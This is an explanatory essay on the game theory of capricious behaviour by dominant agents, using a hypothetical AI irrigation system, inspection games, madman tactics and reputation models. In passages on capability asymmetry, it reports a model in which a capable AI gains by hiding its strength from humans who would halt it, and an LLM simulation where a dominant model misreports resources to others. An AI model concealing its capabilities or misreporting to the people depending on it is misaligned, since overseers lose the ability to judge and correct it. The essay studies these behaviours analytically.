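# Capricious behaviour by a dominant agent: strategic randomization or incoherent goals?

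## What makes a stronger agent's behaviour capricious?

A dominant agent is a player whose abilities or resources let it largely set the terms of its dealings with others, such as the only employer in a remote town or a great power among small neighbours. A highly capable AI system could become one. Weaker players must adapt to a dominant agent and cannot force it to change course, so they are in a bad position when its treatment of them becomes capricious, meaning that it varies in ways they can neither predict nor explain. The term describes only how the behaviour looks to the weaker players, and behaviour that looks this way can have quite different causes.

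Suppose an AI system controls the irrigation water for a valley of forty households. On Monday it grants a request for two hours of flow. On Tuesday it refuses an identical request from the farm next door, and on Friday it shuts off a family whose access it had confirmed a week earlier. The households log its decisions for three months and compare them with the rainfall, the size of each request and who made it, but find no pattern.

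The system may be randomizing on purpose, because users who could predict it would take advantage. It may be building a reputation for irrationality so that people take its threats seriously. Or its goals may conflict or keep changing, so that no single aim explains its decisions. The same log could also come from a system that is not erratic in any of these ways. It may be following a coherent plan too complex for the households to understand, or pursuing a stable goal and making ordinary mistakes.

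### Randomizing on purpose

In game theory, a game is any situation in which at least one party can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. The parties are called players. A strategy is a player's full plan for responding to whatever the others might do, and a payoff is a number representing how highly a player ranks an outcome.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a fugitive must choose a bridge to cross a river, and an armed pursuer on the far side catches him only if she is waiting at the bridge he chooses. The table below simplifies this to two bridges, a safe one and one where falling rocks kill one traveller in ten. Each cell lists the fugitive's payoff first and the pursuer's second. The fugitive's payoff is 1 if he lives, 0 if he dies, and 0.9 if he has a nine-in-ten chance of living.

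| | Pursuer waits at safe bridge | Pursuer waits at rocky bridge |
|---|---|---|
| **Fugitive takes safe bridge** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Fugitive takes rocky bridge** | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 |

If the fugitive reasons his way to either bridge, the pursuer can repeat the reasoning and wait for him there. He does better with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. With these payoffs, he should take the safe bridge with probability 9/19 and the rocky one with probability 10/19. The pursuer then expects the same payoff at either bridge, so she can't exploit his strategy. Her own best mix is to wait at the safe bridge with probability 10/19, and he escapes 9 times in 19. He uses the dangerous bridge slightly more often, even though he doesn't enjoy the danger. The encyclopedia's full version adds a third bridge with cobras that kill one traveller in five,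 and there too the fugitive picks the deadliest bridge most often.

The two mixes form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* gives two conditions for this equilibrium. Each player's action must be the best one given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be correct. In the river game, these beliefs are about probabilities, so the pursuer can know the fugitive's probabilities exactly without knowing where he will cross tonight.

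Strategic randomization means deliberately using a mixed strategy because others could exploit predictable choices. The water system would have a reason to randomize if households drew more than their share on days when they knew no check was coming. It is less obvious why a player who already holds most of the power would need to randomize than why the hunted fugitive would, but the political scientist Steven Brams argued that even a superior being could have reason to act arbitrarily.

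### Seeming irrational, and having no settled aim

Madman tactics address a different problem, credibility. Carrying out some threats would harm the threatener so much that nobody believes them. One remedy is commitment, which means binding oneself visibly and in advance to an action or to a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the Spanish conqueror Cortez, who burned his ships after landing in Mexico. His soldiers could no longer retreat, and he made sure the Aztecs saw the ships burn.

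A player who uses madman tactics tries to get a similar effect without giving up the ships. The player cultivates a reputation for irrationality so that others believe threats they would otherwise dismiss. On this reading, the Friday shut-off was a display for the other thirty-nine households. The tactic also needs assurance (a credible promise of restraint towards those who comply), because a household that expects to lose its water whether or not it obeys has little reason to obey.

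An agent's goals are incoherent when they conflict, change or form a cycle (the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A), so that its choices serve no single stable objective. This explanation undermines the analysis more than the others do, because the payoffs in the river game represent a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia includes the ability to rank outcomes in its definition of an economically rational player. If the water system favours conservation one week and the largest possible harvest the next, or if its preference depends on how a farmer words the request, nobody can fill in its payoffs in the table.

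### Hidden plans and slips

A person playing chess against the engine Stockfish 17 can easily predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, since that would take at least equal skill. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this comparison and extends it to AI systems that steer events in the real world. The smarter these systems are, the harder it is to predict their steps and the easier it is to predict that they will reach their goals.

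The engine differs from a random player in the result of the game. A program that picked each move at random, using the probabilities an onlooker would have given to Stockfish's options, would surprise the onlooker as often as Stockfish does, but it would lose.

The comparison is limited in the valley's case because the households do not know what outcome the water system is working towards. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky can predict the outcome of a game played by the chess champion Garry Kasparov because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. Similarly, a passenger whom a friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict any of the turns but still expects to arrive. Neither could be confident of the outcome without knowing the goal.

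The households could still look for a steady result behind the varying decisions. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that a room thermostat behaves the same way. Nobody can say when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature stays steady. A steady result despite varying actions is evidence that something is controlling it. If the reservoir has stayed close to one level all season while the grants and refusals varied, the agent is probably using them to maintain that level.

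A hidden plan also need not be hostile. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016) catalogue games between unequal minds in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*. In one example, an adult deliberately draws or loses at tic-tac-toe to keep a child interested. The adult's results may look like luck to the child.

Execution noise is a simpler explanation for behaviour that looks capricious. The agent has one stable goal but sometimes fails to do what would serve it: a sensor misreads, or a request ends up in the wrong queue. Game theorists use the term "trembling hand" for a player who intends one action but occasionally takes another. They can analyse play with such errors using McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Errors of this kind scatter around what the agent is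 aiming for, so a long enough log of its behaviour should reveal its goal.

### What dominance changes

Equals can partly check each other's capricious behaviour. Most of their dealings form a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times, so a player who is treated badly can later withhold something or deal with someone else. A dominant agent faces much weaker pressure of this kind.

A weaker party needs leverage to retaliate. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humans and a far more capable AI, and finds two sources of human leverage: the AI's dependence on what humans supply, and the damage they can do to it if bargaining fails. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help, and γ the loss that humans could inflict, as a fraction of its full output. An AI that cares nothing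 for humans will leave them better off than they were before AI only if the share of resources they need for that is smaller than 1 − θ + γ. If such an AI keeps 90 per cent of its productivity without human help, and humans could destroy 5 per cent of its output, it has no reason to leave them more than 15 per cent of resources. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that θ rises and γ falls as AI grows more capable. New kinds of work that only humans can do would make that assumption false.

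Leaving can also harm the weaker side. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, meaning what it would have if the two failed to agree. Mohseni's central observation is that the weaker side's disagreement point can be worse than what it had before the parties met, for instance because the AI has outbid humans for land and energy. Households cannot go back to living off their own wells if the AI has drained the water table. Mohseni grants that this problem does not arise if the stronger side takes nothing that the weaker side has. Caprice is then a nuisance that people can walk away from. The other extreme is what Isaksen and colleagues call a domination game, which the weaker player does not enjoy and may have no choice but to play.

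The weaker player also knows less. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) lists persistent memory, access to broader context and hidden optimization objectives as asymmetries between AI agents and the people who deal with them, but leaves open how these affect behaviour. The weaker player may not even know how strong the other is. In Mohseni's model, if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI gains by looking weaker, provided that hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect. This holds whether or not the AI's goals match the humans' goals, so concealment alone is not a sign of bad intentions.

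Some experimental evidence on what dominance does comes from simulations in which language models play all the parts. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew on a shared pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each $3 a player took gave that player 1 point but reduced every player's return from the shared remainder by 0.75 points, so the taker gained a net 0.25 points and the other three lost 2.25 between them.

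In some versions one player moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. This player was either a "boss", who could take no more than anyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. Borah counted how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Averaged over eleven models, that rate fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss compared with games among equals, by 72.7 per cent with a king, and by 87.3 per cent with a king who could also misreport the size of the pool.

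Detecting the king's false announcements did not help much. OpenAI's o4-mini spotted every false announcement in a separate test, yet its pools lasted an average of 1.2 rounds in the games with a misreporting king. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because o4-mini also let the pool collapse in three of its five games among equals. Borah ran only five games per model and version, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The study also measures greed more than caprice, but it shows how little the subordinate players could do about a dominant one, whatever its motives.

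### Why the cause matters

People who depend on a stronger agent can base their plans on roughly three things: the incentives they can offer it, its promises, and its past behaviour. How useful each one is depends on what makes the agent capricious.

When the capriciousness comes from execution noise, incentives, promises and the agent's track record all keep most of their value. The agent responds to incentives, it means its promises even if it sometimes fails to keep them, and its past error rate predicts its future one fairly well.

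If the water system randomizes strategically, its record is of limited use for prediction. The households could learn that it refuses about one request in five and store water accordingly, but they could not learn which request it will refuse next, and a promise about any particular day would defeat the purpose of randomizing. Rewarding the system for granting requests may also fail to make it grant more, if its game has the same form as the river game. In that game, the fugitive's probabilities depend only on the pursuer's payoffs, because he aims to leave her indifferent about where to wait. Making one bridge more attractive to him would change where she waits but not how often he chooses it.

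An agent using madman tactics has a stable goal, so incentives should work once the households have worked out what it is. The record of the agent's past behaviour is less reliable, because the agent staged part of it to influence them. Promises matter most, because the tactic gives people a reason to comply only if they believe that compliance will protect them.

Incoherent goals are the hardest case. A reward that serves one of the agent's goals may work against another. A promise the agent makes while one goal guides its behaviour gives no assurance of what it will do when another does, and the past frequencies of its actions will continue only while the balance between its goals stays the same. A coherent agent's promises can also be unreliable. Mohseni borrows from the theory of war the point that a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is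 stronger.

A stronger agent's past behaviour is most misleading when the agent has a coherent plan that others can't see. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, with GPT-4o and o3 as kings, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one, when the pool had no later round in which to grow back. A peasant who judged by the earlier rounds would have expected the king to take little again, but someone who knew the payoffs and the number of rounds could have predicted the large take before the game began.

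## When does a stronger player gain by choosing at random?

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic case for randomizing in 1928. He studied two-player games in which whatever one side wins, the other loses. In his analysis, each player assumes the opponent will discover their strategy and respond in the most damaging way, so each picks the strategy whose worst result is least bad.

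In the river game, if a fugitive always uses the same bridge, his worst-case chance of survival is 0, because the pursuer will be waiting there. If he tosses a fair coin, her best reply is to wait at the safe bridge, and he survives with probability 0.45. If he instead takes the safe bridge with probability x, he survives with probability 0.9(1 − x) when she waits there and with probability x when she waits at the rocky one. The first probability falls as x rises and the second grows, so his worst-case chance is highest where they are equal. At that point x = 9/19, and he has a 9/19 chance of surviving (about 0.47) wherever she waits.

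The pursuer can do the same calculation. If she had to pick one bridge and he found out which, her best choice would be the safe one. He would then risk the falling rocks and have a 90 per cent chance of survival. By waiting at the safe bridge with probability 10/19, she limits his chance of survival to 9/19, which is exactly what he can guarantee himself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that these two figures are always equal if both players can randomize over a finite number of actions.

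Game theorists call the equality that fixes x the indifference condition. It makes the fugitive's odds depend on the pursuer's payoffs. This dependence is hard to see in the river game, because her payoffs are the exact opposite of his, and easier to see in games where the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard discusses an odd consequence of this condition in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. If a mixed strategy is rational, so is every move in it, and so is any other lottery over the same moves. If the pursuer waits at the safe bridge with probability 10/19, the fugitive would survive just as often by taking the rocky bridge every time. His only reason to keep to 9/19 is that she might notice and exploit any other probability. Randomizing therefore has value only against an opponent who can detect and exploit a pattern.

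### Inspecting one day in three

Suppose the valley's water system decides each day whether to inspect a household's meter, and the household decides whether to take more than its share. Inspecting lowers the system's payoff by 1. Undetected cheating lowers it by 3, but an inspection catches cheating in time to prevent that loss. The household gets 0 for complying, 2 for cheating undetected and −4 for getting caught. Each cell of the table lists the system's payoff first.

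| | Household complies | Household cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **System inspects** | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| **System does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the household always complies, the system would rather not spend resources on inspecting. If the system never inspects, the household cheats. The system then has a reason to inspect, which gives the household a reason to comply.

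Let q be the probability of an inspection. Cheating gives the household an average payoff of 2(1 − q) − 4q = 2 − 6q, and complying gives it 0. These are equal at q = 1/3. Now let p be the probability that the household cheats. Inspecting gives the system a payoff of −1, and not inspecting gives it −3p on average, so the system is indifferent at p = 1/3. In equilibrium, the system inspects on a third of days and the household cheats on a third of days, and neither knows what the other will do today. The household cheats without being inspected on two days in nine. The system's expected payoff is −1 and the household's is 0.

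Changing the payoffs has counterintuitive effects. Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 reduces how often the system inspects but leaves the rate of cheating unchanged. The household is now indifferent when 2(1 − q) − 10q = 0, so the inspection rate falls to 1/6. The household still cheats one day in three because the system's payoffs have not changed. The system spends less on inspections but loses the same amount to additional undetected cheating, so it still expects −1. Lowering the cost of inspections does reduce cheating. If an inspection costs 0.3, the household cheats only one day in ten, although the system inspects as often as before.

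### Publishing the odds

The system can do much better if it can visibly commit to an inspection rate. Suppose it commits to inspecting with probability 0.35. A household would then expect 2 − 6 × 0.35 = −0.1 from cheating, so it complies. The system loses no water and pays for an inspection on 35 per cent of days. As it lowers the rate towards 1/3, its average cost also approaches 1/3.

Committing to random inspections works better for the system than either fixed policy. If it promised to inspect every day, it would get full compliance but lose 1, and if it promised never to inspect, it would lose 3. The household's expected payoff is 0 with or without the commitment, so only the system gains from it.

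| | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | System's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 4, no commitment | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Penalty 4, published odds | just over 1/3 | 0 | about −1/3 |
| Penalty 10, no commitment | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Penalty 10, published odds | just over 1/6 | 0 | about −1/6 |
| Inspection costs 0.3, penalty 4, no commitment | 1/3 | 1/10 | −0.3 |
| Inspection costs 0.3, penalty 4, published odds | just over 1/3 | 0 | about −0.1 |

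The table also shows that a harsher penalty helps the system only if the system commits to published inspection odds. Without that commitment, it would stop inspecting a household that always complied, since the inspections would find nothing. The household knows this, so it cheats now and then. The commitment works because the system will keep inspecting even when it expects to find nothing.

A strategic randomizer must hide the next draw, but it may gain by publishing the odds. A household that knew nobody would inspect its meter on a given day would cheat that day, whatever the long-run rate. Knowing only the rate, it would see that cheating isn't worthwhile. The fugitive gains nothing by publishing the odds, though the pursuer couldn't exploit them. Publishing them helps in the valley because the interests there are not wholly opposed. The system gains when a household stops cheating,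 and the household loses nothing by stopping.

Households can also check the inspection rate without being able to predict individual inspections. Over 90 days, a rate of 0.35 would produce 31 or 32 inspections on average. A system that secretly inspected only one day in five would produce about 18, which is three standard deviations below that average. If the households didn't want to wait three months, the system could draw lots in front of them each evening to choose which of that day's meters to check.

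In this game, the system chooses at random which households to inspect, but a household that stays within its share never loses anything. Punishing at random would not help the system either. If it shut off some households by lottery, whether or not they had cheated, a household spared by the lottery would still compare 2 − 6q with 0, so the system would still have to inspect a third of the time to make cheating unprofitable. A household that took only its share and lost its water anyway would have some evidence that the system had misread the meter or was doing something other than enforcing the rules through random inspections.

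### Brams's superior being

In *Superior Beings* (first published in 1983), Brams (2007) asks how a being with supernatural powers would play games against ordinary people. He gives the being four such qualities: omniscience, omnipotence, immortality and incomprehensibility. He argues that in certain games the being does best to obscure its choices by acting arbitrarily, which makes it incomprehensible to its opponent. A being could be incomprehensible in this sense even if its reasons were all simple, as long as its best strategy were to choose at random.

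In a review of *Superior Beings*, the mathematician Angela Vierling-Claassen (2008) traces the being's arbitrariness to a conflict between its wish to remain unknowable and people's wish to understand it. The river game has a similar conflict, but over capture instead of understanding.

*Game Theory Meets the Bible* (Crisman, 2016) describes the game Brams uses to make the point about arbitrary treatment. A human plays against a being that is not quite omniscient and detects the human's strategy correctly only with some probability. In some games of this kind, the being should play a mixed strategy and sometimes ignore the choice it believes the human is making, "even at the risk of seeming capricious".

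One reason for a stronger player to sometimes ignore good information comes from what Brams calls the paradox of omniscience, which Crisman explains with the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A human who knows that the other driver is omniscient can simply plan to drive straight on. The omniscient driver foresees this and has to swerve. A player that always acts on its foresight is predictable, and a weaker opponent can exploit that. Occasionally driving straight on regardless would remove the opponent's advantage, though that kind of threat is a madman tactic.

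Imperfect detection is a more ordinary reason to randomize. Suppose the water system has a sensor that is right on 80 per cent of days about whether a household is cheating. If the system inspected after every alarm, a cheating household would face inspection four times in five, so it would comply. Every alarm would then be false, and the system would have no reason to respond. In equilibrium, the system responds to 5 alarms in 12, the household cheats one day in nine, and the system's expected loss falls from 1 to 1/3. A neighbour who knew about the alarms might well call the system capricious for ignoring more than half of them.

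With a perfect sensor, the system would not need the lottery. It would respond to every alarm, so no household would cheat and no alarm would sound. Brams's argument for arbitrary play under imperfect detection therefore depends on a weakness in the stronger player, which enough power to detect cheating would remove.

Brams applies the argument to the problem of evil, the question of how a benevolent and omniscient God could allow suffering. He reasons that if arbitrary behaviour can be rational, people should at least consider that treatment they cannot understand is part of some larger design. Crisman, who writes as a Christian mathematician, finds this too pessimistic about God and points out that Brams leaves benevolence, rectitude and love out of the analysis. The objection also applies to earthly agents, because whether choosing at random is the best strategy depends on the payoffs,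 and an agent that cared how the weaker player fared would have different payoffs.

In the preface to *Superior Beings*, Brams calls the book "emphatically not a work of science". In the last chapter, he describes his findings as conceptual guides to religious and philosophical questions, without empirical support of any kind. They establish that arbitrary treatment is compatible with optimal play in some games, but they don't show that any actual ruler, employer or machine that treats people arbitrarily is playing optimally.

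### Do dominant animals attack at random?

The primatologist Joan Silk proposed in 2002 that dominant primates gain from random aggression against subordinates. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued more broadly that natural selection can favour behaviour that others cannot anticipate, which he calls adaptive unpredictability. Miller's idea is easy to accept for prey, since a hare fleeing a fox gains by zigzagging unpredictably. Silk's proposal needs more evidence, because dominant animals aren't being hunted. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that the attacks are unrelated to what the victims do, and that dominant animals that attack this way do better than those that don't.

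Some evidence comes from baboons. *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons* compares an unusually peaceful troop in the mid-1990s with two others, one of them the same troop about fifteen years earlier. Overall rates of aggression were similar, but fights in the peaceful troop were more often between males within two ranks of each other. High-ranking males in the comparison troops were more likely to attack the lowest-ranking males. The study describes such attacks as particularly stressful for the victims because they are typically unpredictable.

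This fits Silk's account of what a low-ranking animal experiences. But the comparison measures who attacked whom and assumes the attacks were unpredictable. It doesn't show that the attackers chose their victims or timing at random, or that they gained by doing so. The sample is also small, with ten males in the peaceful troop and fifty in the others combined.

An experiment on meerkats provides a more direct test. *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats* describes how researchers suppressed breeding in some subordinate females and then watched 12 dominant females for 1,067 hours. The dominant females attacked the treated subordinates less often, tolerated them at close range for longer and interrupted their foraging less. Much of the aggression evidently depended on whether a subordinate could breed. An observer who didn't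 know which females could breed might have thought the same attacks were random.

*Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* finds that female gorillas direct most of their aggression at lower-ranking females, usually those close to them in rank. About 42 per cent is directed at more powerful females, which is hard to explain as intimidation by the strong. The study attributes the choice of target to the social setting and the animals' needs at the time.

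A secure dominant animal may rarely need to attack. According to the review *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, a male primate who has won a high rank can keep it with little effort by intimidation, sometimes with little more than eye contact. A stare works because it conveys a threat of attack, and occasional unprovoked attacks might keep that threat believable. This is consistent with Silk's proposal, but equally consistent with a dominant male who attacks only those who challenge him.

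None of these studies shows a dominant animal benefiting from true randomness, and the meerkat experiment shows how easily targeted aggression could be mistaken for it. The inspection game doesn't support the proposal either, because random attacks on obedient and disobedient subordinates alike give them no new reason to obey. If such attacks benefit the dominant animal, they must do so in another way, perhaps by leaving subordinates too stressed to challenge it.

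### Where randomizing stops paying

An agent gains nothing by randomizing in secret if one action is best whatever the other player does. If an inspection cost the water system 4 and missed cheating still cost it 3, it would never inspect without a commitment, because any chance of an inspection would raise its expected costs.

In *The revelation game*, Brams describes a game between a superior being and a person. The being can reveal itself or stay hidden, and the person can believe in it or not. The being mainly wants the person to believe, and secondarily to stay hidden. The person mainly wants evidence one way or the other, and secondarily to believe. Each cell gives the being's ranking of the outcome, then the person's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

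| | Person believes | Person does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| **Being reveals itself** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Being stays hidden** | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

The being does better by staying hidden whether or not the person believes. The person can work this out and stops believing, which leaves the being with its third-best outcome. Both would have preferred that the being reveal itself and the person believe. *The Rationality of Belief in a Superior Being*, a chapter of *Superior Beings*, points out that having an action that is always best oddly puts the being at a relative disadvantage, because the person, who has no such action, ends up with a better-ranked outcome than the being does.

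If the two choose independently, the being cannot improve its result by randomizing, because any chance of revealing itself lowers its expected result, whatever the person does. Commitment changes this, as it did in the valley. Suppose, for illustration, that the ranks are amounts and the being binds itself to revealing itself with probability m. Believing then gives the person 2 + 2m and not believing gives 3 − 2m, so the person believes once m exceeds 1/4. The being's expected result is then about 3.75, compared with 2 if it makes no commitment and 3 if it commits to revealing itself every time. So an agent with an obvious best action cannot gain by randomizing secretly, but it may still gain if it can publish its odds first. The water system whose inspections cost 4 is in the same position. It loses 3 a day if it never inspects, but publishing odds of just over 1/3 would stop the cheating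 at an average cost of about 1.33.

Brams looks for a solution that doesn't use randomization. He lets the two sides take turns switching their choices and gives the being "moving power", the stamina to keep switching for longer than the person can. The being alternately reveals itself and hides until the person gives up and settles for belief without evidence. To the person, the evidence comes and goes for no apparent reason, but someone who knew how both sides ranked the outcomes could predict every switch.

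A stronger player also gains nothing by randomizing when the weaker player could not exploit a pattern. Suppose that stealing water in the valley meant digging a ditch for a month, and that any inspection during that time would reveal it. The system could then publish a timetable of weekly inspections and lose nothing. It could also pick its inspection days with a formula too complicated for any household to work out. The households would find those days as unpredictable as a lottery, even though the system would not be randomizing. The more capable the system is compared with the households, the more such formulas it can choose from, although forty households who pool their logs may find a pattern that one would miss.

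Open's *Playing with God*, a magazine review of Brams's work on games with divine beings, objects that game theory is a tool for people of equal or nearly equal intelligence. One of its examples is a banker who can't tell which borrowers will repay, so he sorts them into types and offers each type different terms. A lender with perfect foreknowledge wouldn't need to do this. The review is right that much of game theory deals with uncertainty about the other player, and a far more capable player has less of that uncertainty. But the objection goes too far in limiting game theory to near-equals, since the water system and the households affect each other's results however clever the system is.

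As the gap in power grows, the dominant agent usually has less need to randomize. With published odds, the system's lottery costs a third as much as daily inspections. When an inspection costs 1, the lottery saves 0.67 a day. If better technology cuts that cost to 0.03, the lottery saves only 0.02 a day, and the system might as well inspect everyone every day. A more accurate sensor has a similar effect, as does anything that makes cheating less tempting, such as a larger water allotment.

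Harsher penalties are a partial exception. The inspection rate that deters cheating is 2/(2 + F), where F is the penalty. At a penalty of 198, the system needs to inspect only one day in a hundred, but the rate never reaches zero however high the penalty. An agent that can punish severely but cannot see well will therefore keep inspecting at random, rarely but with ruinous penalties for anyone it catches. If its inspections sometimes find cheating where there was none, some of the people it punishes will be innocent. A dominant agent may also have equally strong rivals. It would have the usual reasons to be unpredictable towards them, and this might affect weaker players who are not the target.

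## Does a reputation for irrationality help the stronger side?

Suppose a great power demands a border town from a small neighbour and threatens war if the neighbour refuses. The town is worth 15 to the great power and 20 to the neighbour. In a war, the great power would lose 60 and the neighbour 100. The neighbour would hand over the town if it were sure that refusing meant war. But it can see that the great power would lose 60 fighting for something worth 15, so it doesn't believe the threat and keeps the town.

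A great power that didn't consider what it would lose in a war would get the town. The economist Thomas Schelling generalized the point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), writing that many of the attributes of rationality "are strategic disabilities in certain conflict situations". The political scientist Roseanne McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, traces the idea from that book onward. Schelling's later examples include an anarchist fanatic and patients in mental hospitals, who can get their way by threatening to kill themselves because the people around them believe they would do it. Strategists call this idea, which underlies madman tactics, the rationality of irrationality.

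### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Schelling also looked for ways a sane player could use a threat too large to be believed. One is to scale it down by threatening only a chance of the outcome. For example, a country can threaten a one-in-four chance of nuclear war, since it can't fight a quarter of one.

Suppose the great power could bind itself to a lottery that leads to war with probability 0.25 if the neighbour refuses. The neighbour would then lose 25 on average by refusing, which is more than the town is worth, so it would give in. Any probability above 0.2 would work. If the neighbour refused anyway, the great power would lose 15 on average, instead of the 60 it would lose from certain war. If one neighbour in ten refuses out of pride or miscalculation, the great power loses an average of 6 per demand when it threatens certain war and 1.5 when it threatens the lottery.

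The great power would still rather not hold the lottery once the neighbour has refused, so it needs a way to commit itself, just as the water system that publishes its inspection odds does. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" gets around this problem because the threatener doesn't fully control whether the threat is carried out. The great power moves troops to the border, where a nervous patrol or a misread radar signal could start a war that neither government wants. It never has to decide to go to war, but it must be able to end the risk when the neighbour concedes.

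### Ellsberg's blackmailer and Nixon's threat

In March 1959, the strategic analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave a public lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness". He imagined a blackmailer who backs a demand with a threat of war, and described two kinds of apparent madness that would make the threat work. The first is unpredictability, which leads the victim to think that "this blackmailer is at least 1% likely to do anything". The second is unusual payoffs. A blackmailer of this kind is consistent and calculates correctly, but doesn't mind the losses a war would bring or won't accept anything short of total victory.

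A 1 per cent chance of war wouldn't persuade the neighbour in the example above, because the expected loss is only 1 and the town is worth 20. The loss from war would have to exceed 2,000 for that chance to be enough. This is why unpredictability looked so promising to people thinking about nuclear weapons, and a reason to doubt that unpredictability works as well with smaller threats. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant the theory as a warning about what America's adversaries might do, not as advice to American leaders.

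Richard Nixon gave the idea its name. He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", and predicted that their leader, Ho Chi Minh, would be in Paris within two days begging for peace. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet Union would notice and press North Vietnam to settle. No settlement followed, and American troops stayed in the war until 1973. According to research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, cited by McManus, Nixon, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the leaders of North Korea all failed to convince their opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

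Nixon may have based his "madman theory" on threats that were credible without anyone thinking the president irrational. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* traces his idea to the 1950s, when he watched President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threaten adversaries with nuclear weapons. Those threats were credible because the United States had used atomic bombs on Japan only a decade earlier and because of Eisenhower's record in the Second World War.

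### A reputation for always fighting

Nixon wanted to end one war, but a dominant agent may deal with a long series of weaker players. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that it is surprisingly hard to justify treating the early ones harshly to intimidate the rest. In his game, a chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a challenger decides whether to open a rival shop. The challenger earns 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the chain accommodates it, and b − 1 if it enters and the chain starts a price war, where b is between 0 and 1. The chain earns more than 1 if the challenger stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it starts a price war.

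In the last town, the chain has no later challengers to deter, so it accommodates. The challenger in the second-to-last town knows this, so it knows that a fight there could not change what happens in the last town. The chain therefore accommodates that challenger too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. If everyone knows the chain's payoffs and knows that it is rational, every challenger enters and the chain never fights.

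Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small chance that the chain is a type that gains from fighting and always fights. Only the chain knows whether it is this type. A challenger stays out if the chance of a fight is greater than b. In the last town, only a chain that gains from fighting would fight, so the challenger stays out only if it puts the chance of facing such a chain above b.

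In the next-to-last town, an ordinary chain will sometimes fight too, to pass for the kind that always fights. Challengers currently believe with probability p that the chain is that kind, and a belief above b would deter a challenger in the last town. When p is below b, the ordinary chain fights just often enough that a fight raises the belief to b. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p/b. The challenger stays out if p/b is greater than b, which means p must be greater than b². Each additional town multiplies the threshold by b again, so with n towns left, a belief above bⁿ is enough to deter.

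| Encounters left | Belief needed to deter, if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | about 0.03 |
| 10 | about 0.001 |

With ten towns to go, challengers stay out if they see about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is irrational. If that chance starts at one in ten, they stay out until only three towns are left. The next challenger then enters, and a rational chain fights it one time in three.

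This is a reputation for one consistent kind of irrationality, and a single lapse destroys it. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, a chain that accommodates even one challenger reveals that it is ordinary, and every later challenger enters. A chain that fought in one town and accommodated in the next for no visible reason would therefore lose its reputation. The ordinary chain does choose at random near the end of the game, but it hopes to be mistaken for a chain that always fights.

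Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by giving the challengers a different doubt. They suspect that the incumbent might be following a simple rule, either always to fight or always to share the market, so a challenger who sees a fight has reason to expect another. Without that suspicion, challengers could learn nothing about the incumbent's future behaviour from its past, and it could not build a reputation. The reputation is worth more when the firm has more encounters ahead and when it gives future profits more weight. Milgrom and Roberts point to shipping companies that sent "fighting ships" to undercut new entrants, although they grant that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter others.

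Both models are about challengers with no reputation of their own. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a single challenger that keeps coming back and might itself be tough. Then both sides may fight, each hoping the other will give up first, even though each is almost certainly losing money while fighting.

### When conceding buys nothing

Schelling illustrated the need for assurance with the threat "One more step and I shoot," which deters only if the other person believes that stopping will save them.

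So the weaker player has to compare the risk of resisting with the risk of conceding. It should concede only if

(chance of attack after resisting − chance of attack after conceding) × loss from an attack > cost of conceding.

Let an attack cost the small neighbour 100 and the town be worth 20, as before.

| Great power's behaviour | Chance of attack after resisting | Chance of attack after conceding | Most the neighbour would give up | Does it hand over the town? |
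|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mostly those who resist | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30 | Yes |
| Attacks erratically | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Attacks regardless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | No |

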